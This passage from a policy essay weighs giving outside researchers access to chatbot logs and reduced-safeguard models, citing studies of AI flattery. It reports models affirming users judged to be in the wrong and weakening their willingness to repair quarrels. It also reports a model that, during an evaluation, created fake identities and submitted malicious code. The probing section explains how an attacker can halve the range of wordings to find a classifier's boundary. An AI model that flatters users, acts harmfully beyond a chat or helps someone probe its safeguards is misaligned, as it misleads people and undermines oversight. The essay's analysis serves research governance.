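An outside review body would have its own biases. Government institutes tend to care most about weapons and cyberattacks, so a body run by one might give studies of flattery low priority. Established professors would probably do better than doctoral students, as they do with most grants. Companies would still know more than the reviewers about what a log might reveal, and could exaggerate the risk. But a rejected applicant with a good proposal could try a second body or go to court, whereas a company's refusal to share its own system is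 usually final.

Getting companies to provide access is harder than choosing who receives it. When Harrington and Vermeulen wrote, the UK's AI safety institute had been unable to get access to models before release, even though companies had voluntarily committed to provide it. A committee of psychologists with no legal powers would be unlikely to do better. It could distribute any credits and accounts companies donated, which would already make selection fairer. To give anyone the router's logs, it would need a law requiring companies to provide them or a contract that companies couldn't end because of an unwelcome paper.

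## The case for giving outside scientists access

Whether a law, a contract or a company's own policy gives scientists router logs and conversation records, somebody has to justify it. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Conversations with AI systems have effects that matter to the public.
2. The public needs findings about those effects that don't rest on the developer's word.
3. Researchers can't get some of those findings with ordinary accounts and APIs.
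4. Outside scientists should therefore have more access, unless its costs are greater than its benefits.

The argument also assumes that access would produce the missing findings and that scientists are the right people to look for them. Government inspectors or hired auditors could also be independent. But the evaluators that companies gave access to in 2026 mostly looked for deception and dangerous skills, so someone else would have to study flattery and dependence.

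### What flattery does to people

Many people already take personal problems to chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. The researchers tested whether flattery in such conversations changes how people judge their own conduct.

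The team first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight. Each model answered three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice, which Reddit users or advice columnists had already answered;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all from writers whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong;
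- 6,560 statements describing actions that could cause harm, such as lying or forging a signature.

On the forum posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On the harmful actions, the average was 47%.

The study's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper puts the models 48% higher. The 48 must be percentage points, because The Decoder reports that even the least flattering model was 38 percentage points above the human rate. The models' average was therefore about 87%, more than twice the human rate, and not the 58% or so that most readers would assume. This average includes only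 replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the typical model meant 885 of the 3,027. The rest were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. A system prompt told the model to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how far the flattered group's average differed from the criticised group's, on a scale from 1 to 7:

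| | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's style | Imagined quarrel, varying its stated author | Live chat about a real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, had the smallest effects. They are still unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals exclude zero (about 0.8 to 1.3 for belief and −0.75 to −0.22 for repair). Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

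People rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the model that wrote them. They rated flattering and non-flattering models as equally objective, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery (Stanford University, 2026).

All these measurements came immediately after the exchange, so they don't show whether anyone apologised less in the following weeks. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, although Pulipaka and colleagues found plenty of flattery in newer ones. The study is still closely relevant to the case of the man who cut off his sister. Flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and his chatbot never suggested that she might have another reason for her silence.

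### Tappin's objection

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin accepts that the experiments measured the difference between a flattering AI and a critical one. But he argues that they did not measure the harm of using a flattering chatbot, because that harm depends on what people would have done without it.

The live chat can illustrate his point. Calculated from the published differences, the average rating people gave their own rightness was about 4.2 in the criticised group and about 5.2 in the flattered group. If the man's wife would have taken his side and left him at 5.2, the flattering chatbot did him no harm compared with talking to her. If he would otherwise have thought it over alone and ended at 4.2, the chatbot made him a point more certain that he was right. The experiment can't show which comparison applies to him.

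The study also did not include a neutral chatbot. The critical version had instructions to regard the user's actions as morally unacceptable, so some of the gap may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took neutral replies as support.

The human comparison has a similar weakness, since strangers on Reddit may be much harsher than friends. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this in a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use chatbots in several roles. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often expect AI to be neutral. They agree that it is an open question whether friends and relatives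 would differ more or less from the chatbots.

Whether a chatbot seems helpful can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities didn't reduce it. The study didn't include time spent among friends, which might have reduced loneliness more than the chatbot did.

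Tappin is right that the *Science* study doesn't establish net harm, but the case for access requires only that these conversations have effects that matter. If nobody knows whether chatbots make quarrels worse for millions of people or slightly better, the public has good reason to find out.

The right comparison also depends on the decision, as Tappin himself says. A parent who wonders whether a teenager should confide in a chatbot needs to know what the teenager would do instead. A company choosing between a more and a less flattering version of a chatbot needs to compare the two. Cheng's design is closer to that, though an even-handed version would be a more realistic alternative than one that condemns the user.

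### Whether the developer's word is enough

Companies have more data on these effects than any university, but the public can use only what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company disclosed. The average score was about 41.

Companies scored especially low on disclosing what happens after they release a model. They earned 25% of the points for data on how people use their models, and 29% for information about impact, such as who uses the models and in what products. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its leading model. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its tests of risk.

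Rust cites the index because the average score had fallen from 58 the year before. That fall is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The team had also made some of the others stricter and was scoring several companies for the first time. Wan and colleagues do identify some real reversals. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

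The index has two further limits as evidence for access. OpenAI gets no point for researcher credits, although its Researcher Access Program was taking applications in March 2025, so a missing point doesn't prove that a company offers nothing. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is accurate, so readers might still have to take the word of a company that scored 100.

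A defender of the companies can point out that they publish unwelcome results. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and documented cases where the chatbot undermined users' ability to make decisions. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it, and at first they rated the problematic conversations positively. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback when training the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Wan and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing more than Anthropic about its products' effects on mental health.

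These are serious disclosures, and no university could have produced the Anthropic analysis. But readers can't tell what a company has left out of its reports. OpenAI's admission was about an update that had already caused a public backlash. If only internal tests had revealed a less obvious kind of flattery, OpenAI might have published the results, but nobody outside would have known if it hadn't.

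Flattery also creates a conflict of interest. In the live chat, participants who had talked to the flattering model rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than those who had talked to the critical one. A company that finds and fixes flattery in its model may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a good reason for someone who doesn't profit from the product to repeat the measurement, though it doesn't show that any company has hidden a result. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators could require audits of flattery before a model's release.

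### What researchers can find out without special access

The *Science* study is the strongest counterexample to the claim that scientists need more access. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the methods in a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the three experiments. To measure flattery, they queried a dated version of GPT-4o through the ordinary API, reached Claude through Anthropic's console, and ran open-weight models themselves or through a hosting company. For the live chat, they made GPT-4o flatter or criticise people with a system prompt, which any API customer can write. They paid the 1,604 participants $2.50 or $4 each. The total, about $5,200 before fees and payments to people who didn't qualify, is within the budget of many psychology departments.

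*AI Pandering* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, tests whether ChatGPT and Grok adjust political information to suit the user. Simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of the conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The researchers then looked for a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

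Researchers may not need a company's help even to answer Tappin's question about what chatbots replace. He suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, including time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a product for a while. Volunteers could take part in both without OpenAI's permission. The research would still be difficult. People misremember how they spend their time, and chatbots may change the alternatives, since, as Tappin notes, the friend someone would have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

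Outsiders have more trouble when the question concerns a particular product. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in models that they mostly reached through APIs, and the Princeton audit found that GPT-4o could behave very differently in the app. Their experiments also show what flattery does to people, but not why ChatGPT flatters them. The following table sorts some of the main questions by what researchers still lack:

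| Question | What outsiders can do now | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Does flattery make people less willing to apologise? | Assign people at random to a flattering or critical chatbot | Nothing essential |
| Does a chatbot adjust facts to a user's politics? | Run scripted conversations | Nothing essential, for the version they test |
| Does using a chatbot leave people lonelier than what they would otherwise have done? | Use diaries, or ask volunteers to give up the chatbot | A record of product changes, if the study lasts months |
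| Did the product become more flattering after an update? | Compare conversations from before and after, if they started in time | Old versions and dated records of changes |
| Which layer makes the product flatter people? | Show possible causes in an open-weight model | Logs, and a switch for each layer |
| How many users receive replies that strengthen a delusion, and who are they? | Study volunteers' chat histories | A random sample of conversations, or totals from the company's logs |

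Researchers can already answer many questions about how a certain kind of reply affects people. They need more access to find out how often a product gives such replies, when it started giving them, and which layer of the product causes them.

Outsiders need to understand the cause to check a claimed repair, even though a company could investigate it itself. If OpenAI announced that retraining had made ChatGPT less flattering, outsiders who tested only ChatGPT could not tell whether the improvement came from the router instead.

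The argument therefore supports access to dated versions, logs, switches and samples of conversations for studies that need them. It gives much less support for general access to weights or training data, and no reason to delay the cheaper experiments until companies agree to share more.

### The dispute over anthropomorphism

Flattery is fairly easy to define, but Rust is also interested in the direction a long conversation takes. He calls this direction the conversation's purpose, though he doesn't mean that the machine has an intention. A sceptic might object that the direction is an artefact, and that studying it encourages people to see minds in machines.

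If the apparent direction is due to chance, it should disappear when a researcher repeats the conversation. To find out whether the user alone creates it, she could copy the conversation about the sister at turn 2 and continue 50 copies from a reply that accepts the supposed quarrel and 50 from a reply that questions it, with the same simulated user in each. If about as many conversations end with the letter in both groups, the chatbot's early reply probably didn't determine where the conversation went.

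The apparent direction could also come from a hidden layer, as Rust himself suspects. A researcher would need logs and a way to turn the layer on and off to test this, which is a reason to give her access. Even then, the behaviour would still matter to users, because a faulty memory feature affects everyone who has it turned on.

Rust agrees that people shouldn't treat chatbots as persons, and he accepts warnings about misplaced trust and emotional dependence. In response to the concern that the research encourages belief in machine minds, he says scientists can study how chatbots affect people without claiming that the machines are conscious. In his view, "It is only prediction" and "It feels alive" both fail to address what happens to a person's thinking during a long exchange.

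The *Science* study supports him, because Cheng and colleagues measured people's willingness to apologise without deciding whether GPT-4o understood anything. They also tested whether a humanlike manner made flattery more powerful, and found that a warm, friendly style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, the team told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally.

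These results suggest that a chatbot can influence people even when they don't mistake it for a person. The effect was stronger among participants who considered the adviser objective, so treating a machine as an impartial judge may be at least as risky as treating it as a friend. But both experiments used a single written reply about an imagined quarrel, and a humanlike manner might matter much more to someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for months.

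Researchers can also reduce the risk that a study misleads its participants. After the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told all participants that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance and was not a real judgement of their behaviour.

The sceptic has a better case against some of Rust's vocabulary. Rust defends words such as "purpose", "trust" and "resonance". He defines "purpose" carefully, but people who read in a newspaper that scientists have found purpose in a chatbot's conversations won't see his definition. Some of his questions would be easy to put in plainer terms. For example, to study when a conversation "over-stabilises" a mistaken premise, a researcher could count the turns before the chatbot questions it.

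It is much less clear how to measure resonance. Rust appeals to what experienced users already recognise, but people who notice nothing unusual in their conversations are less likely to write about them. Access reviewers could reasonably ask applicants what they will measure and what result would prove them wrong. That would exclude some of what interests Rust most, at least until someone can measure it.

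## The case against access, and the replies

A company may have good reason to refuse a psychologist the access she asks for, even if she knows exactly what she wants to measure. Most of the objections come from companies, which have an interest in avoiding scrutiny, but events in 2026 support several of these objections. Their strength depends largely on whether she wants the deployed product with a log of what each layer did (disclosed-intervention access) or a model with safety layers switched off (reduced-safeguard access).

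### Help for attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their best models could help someone do serious harm if they had no safeguards. In August, Anthropic explained that Fable 5 had blocked almost every biology question at launch because the company's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities he couldn't find anywhere else. His questions might also resemble a legitimate scientist's. To develop the blood pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask about the same thing. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which Anthropic published before it released Fable 5, adds that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking skills.

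Outsiders can't fully check these findings, and a company may gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful. But Anthropic gave up business from biologists by blocking their questions, which suggests it meant the warning.

How much danger a researcher would add depends on which protection she asks the company to remove. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with all its safeguards on, and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work and to refuse less often, completed 95.0%. On this test, nearly all the protection came from the model's training. A psychologist who wants to switch off classifiers would get something like Sol without its system-level safeguards, while a helpful-only version might behave more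 like GPT-5.6-Cyber. The classifiers may still matter a great deal against someone who spends days rewording a request, which the test apparently didn't measure.

She would rarely need the protections against the most dangerous uses switched off. The man's conversation about his sister has nothing to do with viruses or software flaws, so the company could switch off the distress router and leave the biology and hacking classifiers running. This resolves most of the objection for studies of flattery and correction. The dangers in her own subject would remain, because a model without its distress safeguards might describe methods of suicide or help a controlling husband isolate his wife.

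Helpful-only versions remain the hardest case. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that might eventually make them safer. During training, text about a dangerous subject such as virology changes only a separate group of artificial neurons, which the company can later delete. With four subjects, the company can keep or delete each one, so one round of training yields 16 possible versions of the model. A psychologist could then use a model that never refuses a request but knows little virology. However, the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in any production model.

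### Stolen and faked accounts

Even if every approved researcher is honest, someone else may use her account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported that a few members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside evaluation contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they built simple websites with it rather than attacking anyone, but could also reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

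The group did no known damage, but the incident is strong evidence for the objection. Only about 40 organizations were getting access to the model at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), yet strangers still got in through an outside tester's login. A programme for hundreds of university laboratories would have many more logins to protect.

A model can also do damage while an authorized tester is using it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in July, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A study of conversation can largely avoid this risk by giving the model no tools for acting outside the chat.

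Companies nevertheless give vetted outsiders less restricted models. As early as 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after checking their organizations and security practices by hand. The company now has a formal scheme for security work, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out, and OpenAI has a similar one called Daybreak:

| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
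|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie for individuals; Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Evidence of past security work, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | Review in collaboration with the US government, at most 25 users |
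| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red | Individuals and organizations | Identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations, hardware security keys for individuals |

The two companies evidently think they can screen people well enough to give them help with hacking. Their confidence doesn't prove that the screening works, because neither scheme's description includes the number of dishonest applicants who got through. But if Anthropic can check a freelance bug hunter in two days, it can probably check a psychologist whose university has already reviewed her study, and most of what she wants is less dangerous than help with hacking.

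Engineers can also make a stolen login less useful. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, along with records of who connected and what they did. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one participant warned that special access makes its holders targets for hackers and spies. Another argued that a company could keep the overall risk from rising much if it gave access to about one outsider for every five employees who have it.

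So far, these schemes serve security professionals and, through a separate Anthropic programme, life scientists. A psychologist can't apply to either company to study conversation on the same terms. However, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current Fable and Mythos still differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic therefore already runs the kind of matched pair that would let a researcher see what the safeguards change.

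### Imitation by rivals

Companies also worry that research access would help competitors copy their models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the replies. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The allegations rest on Anthropic's own records and some corroboration from industry partners. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

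Some features that scientists want also help rivals imitate a model. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training examples in bulk. Token probabilities give a rival more information from each reply because they show how the model ranked the words it didn't choose. Charnock and colleagues point out that they can also reveal details of a model's size and design. Anthropic also lists educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, so a "researcher" label doesn't guarantee that an account is genuine.

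A typical research study is very small by comparison. The experiment on the system prompt, memory and router would need 11,200 replies. DeepSeek's alleged campaign, the smallest of the three, was more than 13 times as large, and MiniMax's was more than 1,100 times as large. Moonshot and MiniMax also mainly sought skills such as programming and using software tools, and a rival would learn little about those from conversations about a missed family lunch.

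A limit on each account wouldn't be enough, because the fraudulent accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, far fewer than one honest study needs. The company would have to verify the people behind the accounts and limit the programme's total volume. It could also return probabilities for only a few tokens, since a researcher tracking the chatbot's confidence that the sister is angry needs only the probability of "yes" after each turn.

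Measures against copying could damage research. Anthropic lists heavy volume and highly repetitive prompts as signs of distillation, and the experiment would send each opening message 40 times. The company is also developing safeguards that make Claude's replies less useful to copyists, and these could also alter a psychologist's data without the psychologist knowing. Registering the study in advance would help prevent this.

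Volume limits don't protect trade secrets, because a single log could reveal the whole system prompt. Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators who work with several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. A researcher could agree to publish what an instruction does without publishing its wording, but other laboratories would need access to that wording to repeat her work.

### Probing the safeguards

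Anthropic defended Fable's hidden safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one for weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has a request that a classifier blocks and a harmless version that it allows, and he writes 1,023 versions in between, each slightly more explicit than the last. He tries the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary between allowed and blocked versions, and keeps halving the range. If every block comes with a notice, ten tries are enough to find the most explicit version that gets through. Real classifiers don't rank wordings so neatly, but the notices still help him. Without them, he has to guess from each answer whether a safeguard has weakened it.

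A company can make probing less useful by also blocking requests that are close to the boundary but probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable than for earlier models and accepted more false alarms as a result.

Anthropic's August update weakens the claim that visible safeguards have to cause so many false alarms, because it cut biology fallbacks sharply while keeping them visible. The company rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. Many of the false alarms therefore came from an imprecise classifier, although Fable still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic has not relied on this objection for Fable since it made the hidden safeguard visible.

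The logs that researchers want would reveal more than a notice does. An attacker who sees a classifier's scores can tell which failed wordings came closer, so he can improve even when every attempt fails. Probing is therefore mainly an objection to disclosed-intervention access, because under reduced-safeguard access a classifier that is switched off gives no signal.

Delaying the logs by a month works only if the company also limits how many messages each person can test. Ten tries made one at a time would take the attacker ten months, but without a limit he could send all 1,023 versions at once and find the boundary in the first release. Even with a limit of 31 tries a month, he could find it in two months by spacing the first 31 evenly to divide the range into 32 parts, then doing the same within the right part the next month.

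Confidential disclosure to verified researchers is a better answer, because an attacker would first have to get into the programme. The company could also vary the detail by subject. For hacking and biology, the log might record only whether a classifier acted, while for distress it could give the score and threshold. Knowing how ChatGPT recognises grief doesn't help anyone make a weapon. It might help a person in danger avoid the more careful model, so a psychologist should describe the kinds of message that trigger the router without publishing exact wordings. Ordinary users would still not know when a hidden safeguard had changed their replies.

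### Harm to participants

A delay in releasing logs is also a problem when a study has live participants. If the router diverts a participant's message because it hints at suicide, the research team needs to know that evening rather than a month later. Immediately alerting a clinician on the team, without sharing the classifier's score, would protect the participant and reveal little about the safeguard.

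With disclosed-intervention access, participants use the same product as everyone else, and most of the added risk comes from asking them to use it more. Reduced-safeguard access raises a more serious objection because the researcher herself removes the protection. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, eight turns with a flattering chatbot left people less willing to repair a real relationship than eight turns with a critical one. A volunteer who talks for weeks to a model with reduced safeguards might send a letter that ends contact with his sister, and explaining the experiment to him afterwards wouldn't undo that.

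Universities normally require an ethics committee to approve research on people. The committee judges whether the knowledge a study is likely to produce justifies the risk and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. It can require researchers to exclude people with a history of psychosis, keep a clinician on call, and stop the study early if certain conditions are met.

An ethics committee can't determine how large the risk is if nobody has tested that version of the model on people. Even if none of 100 volunteers in a pilot study came to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence range. Consent is also less reliable in a study of delusion, because the people who become most deluded may be the least able to decide whether to continue. Relatives who could be affected have no chance to refuse, because they aren't participants.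 And under US federal rules on human research, committees should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. Someone else, perhaps the body that grants access, has to consider whether a company could use a paper to learn how to make people dependent on its chatbot.

To avoid exposing anyone to the unprotected model, the researcher can instead replay a donated conversation up to the reply she wants to study. The ordinary product and the version with a safeguard switched off each generate that reply 20 times. Clinicians then judge whether each reply would probably strengthen the user's false belief, without knowing which version wrote it.

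This shows how a safeguard changes the reply, but the clinicians are predicting harm rather than observing it. To measure an effect on people, the researcher could add a protection instead of removing one. Half her volunteers would use the ordinary product, and half a version that asks a question before it accepts a guess about somebody's motives. If the second group had fewer lasting quarrels, she would have evidence that accepting such guesses does harm, without giving anyone less protection than usual.

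She still wouldn't learn how months of using an unprotected model affect vulnerable people. The objection holds on this question, and no form of access would make it right to test it by experiment.

### The cost of upkeep and support

Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but accept that it takes staff time and that companies may lack people experienced in setting it up securely. They suggest adopting common standards, so that each agreement takes less negotiation, and assigning one employee to coordinate each evaluation. Both ideas would suit academic studies, although a company hosting fifty of them would need a team of coordinators.

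The replies themselves are cheap. If a user's messages average 100 tokens and the model's replies average 300, a 20-turn conversation takes about 78,000 tokens of input and 6,000 of output, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn. At the starting price of Mythos 5.2, which is $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, the experiment's 560 conversations would cost about $480. A long system prompt or written reasoning could multiply this several times, but the total would probably still be less than a month's pay for a research assistant.

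Old versions cost more because they occupy computers even when nobody is using them. A hypothetical retired model running on eight processors, each renting for $3 an hour, would cost about $210,000 a year to keep available. Loading it for only one week each quarter would cut that to about $16,000, and researchers could plan their work around those weeks. A large model might need several times as many processors. Engineers would also have to keep the old router, memory and filters working, and these may depend on software the company has since replaced.

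This is a good argument against preserving every version of every layer forever, but a much weaker one against keeping a few dated versions while studies are using them, especially if researchers or public funders pay part of the cost.

### Findings in court

Companies may also fear that research will help people sue them. Families have already sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes a companionship app, over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. If a study shows that a router misses certain suicidal messages, and someone later dies after sending one, the family's lawyers can argue that the company knew of the fault. Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk of reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public.

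For the public, however, an accurate finding that helps an injured family is a benefit of research. Refusing access wouldn't necessarily keep the evidence out of court, because a judge can order a company to produce its own records. Researchers can also publish damaging findings about chatbots without a company's logs, as Moore and colleagues did using only donated histories. Logs might also help a company's defence by showing that the router had worked and the careful model had recommended a crisis line.

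A mistaken finding is a more reasonable worry, since it could seriously harm a company before anyone corrected it. Researchers could give the company 30 days to point out errors before publication, without giving it a veto. In transportation, US law goes further by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can state what caused a crash without deciding who pays. A similar rule for chatbot studies might make companies more cooperative, but it could deprive injured users of their best evidence.

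Lawsuits are a greater concern with disclosed-intervention access, because its logs record how the product responded to real people. A test with the safeguards off produces replies that no user received, although it might still be evidence that the company knew what those safeguards were blocking.

### Objections by access mode

| Objection | Reduced-safeguard access | Disclosed-intervention access |
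|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | Applies, most strongly to helpful-only versions | Hardly applies, since the safeguards stay on |
| Stolen or faked accounts | Applies; a thief gets the less restricted model | Applies less; a thief gets the ordinary product and its logs |
| Imitation by rivals | Applies if access includes high volumes, token probabilities or written reasoning | Applies on the same conditions; logs may also expose trade secrets |
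| Probing | Applies little while the classifier is off | Applies, most strongly to scores and thresholds |
| Harm to participants | Applies to live studies, but not to replayed conversations | Applies little beyond the risks of ordinary use |
| Upkeep and support | Applies: separate versions, switches and vetting | Applies: logs and old versions of each layer |
| Findings in court | Applies, but the replies reached no user | Applies more strongly, since the logs record what users received |
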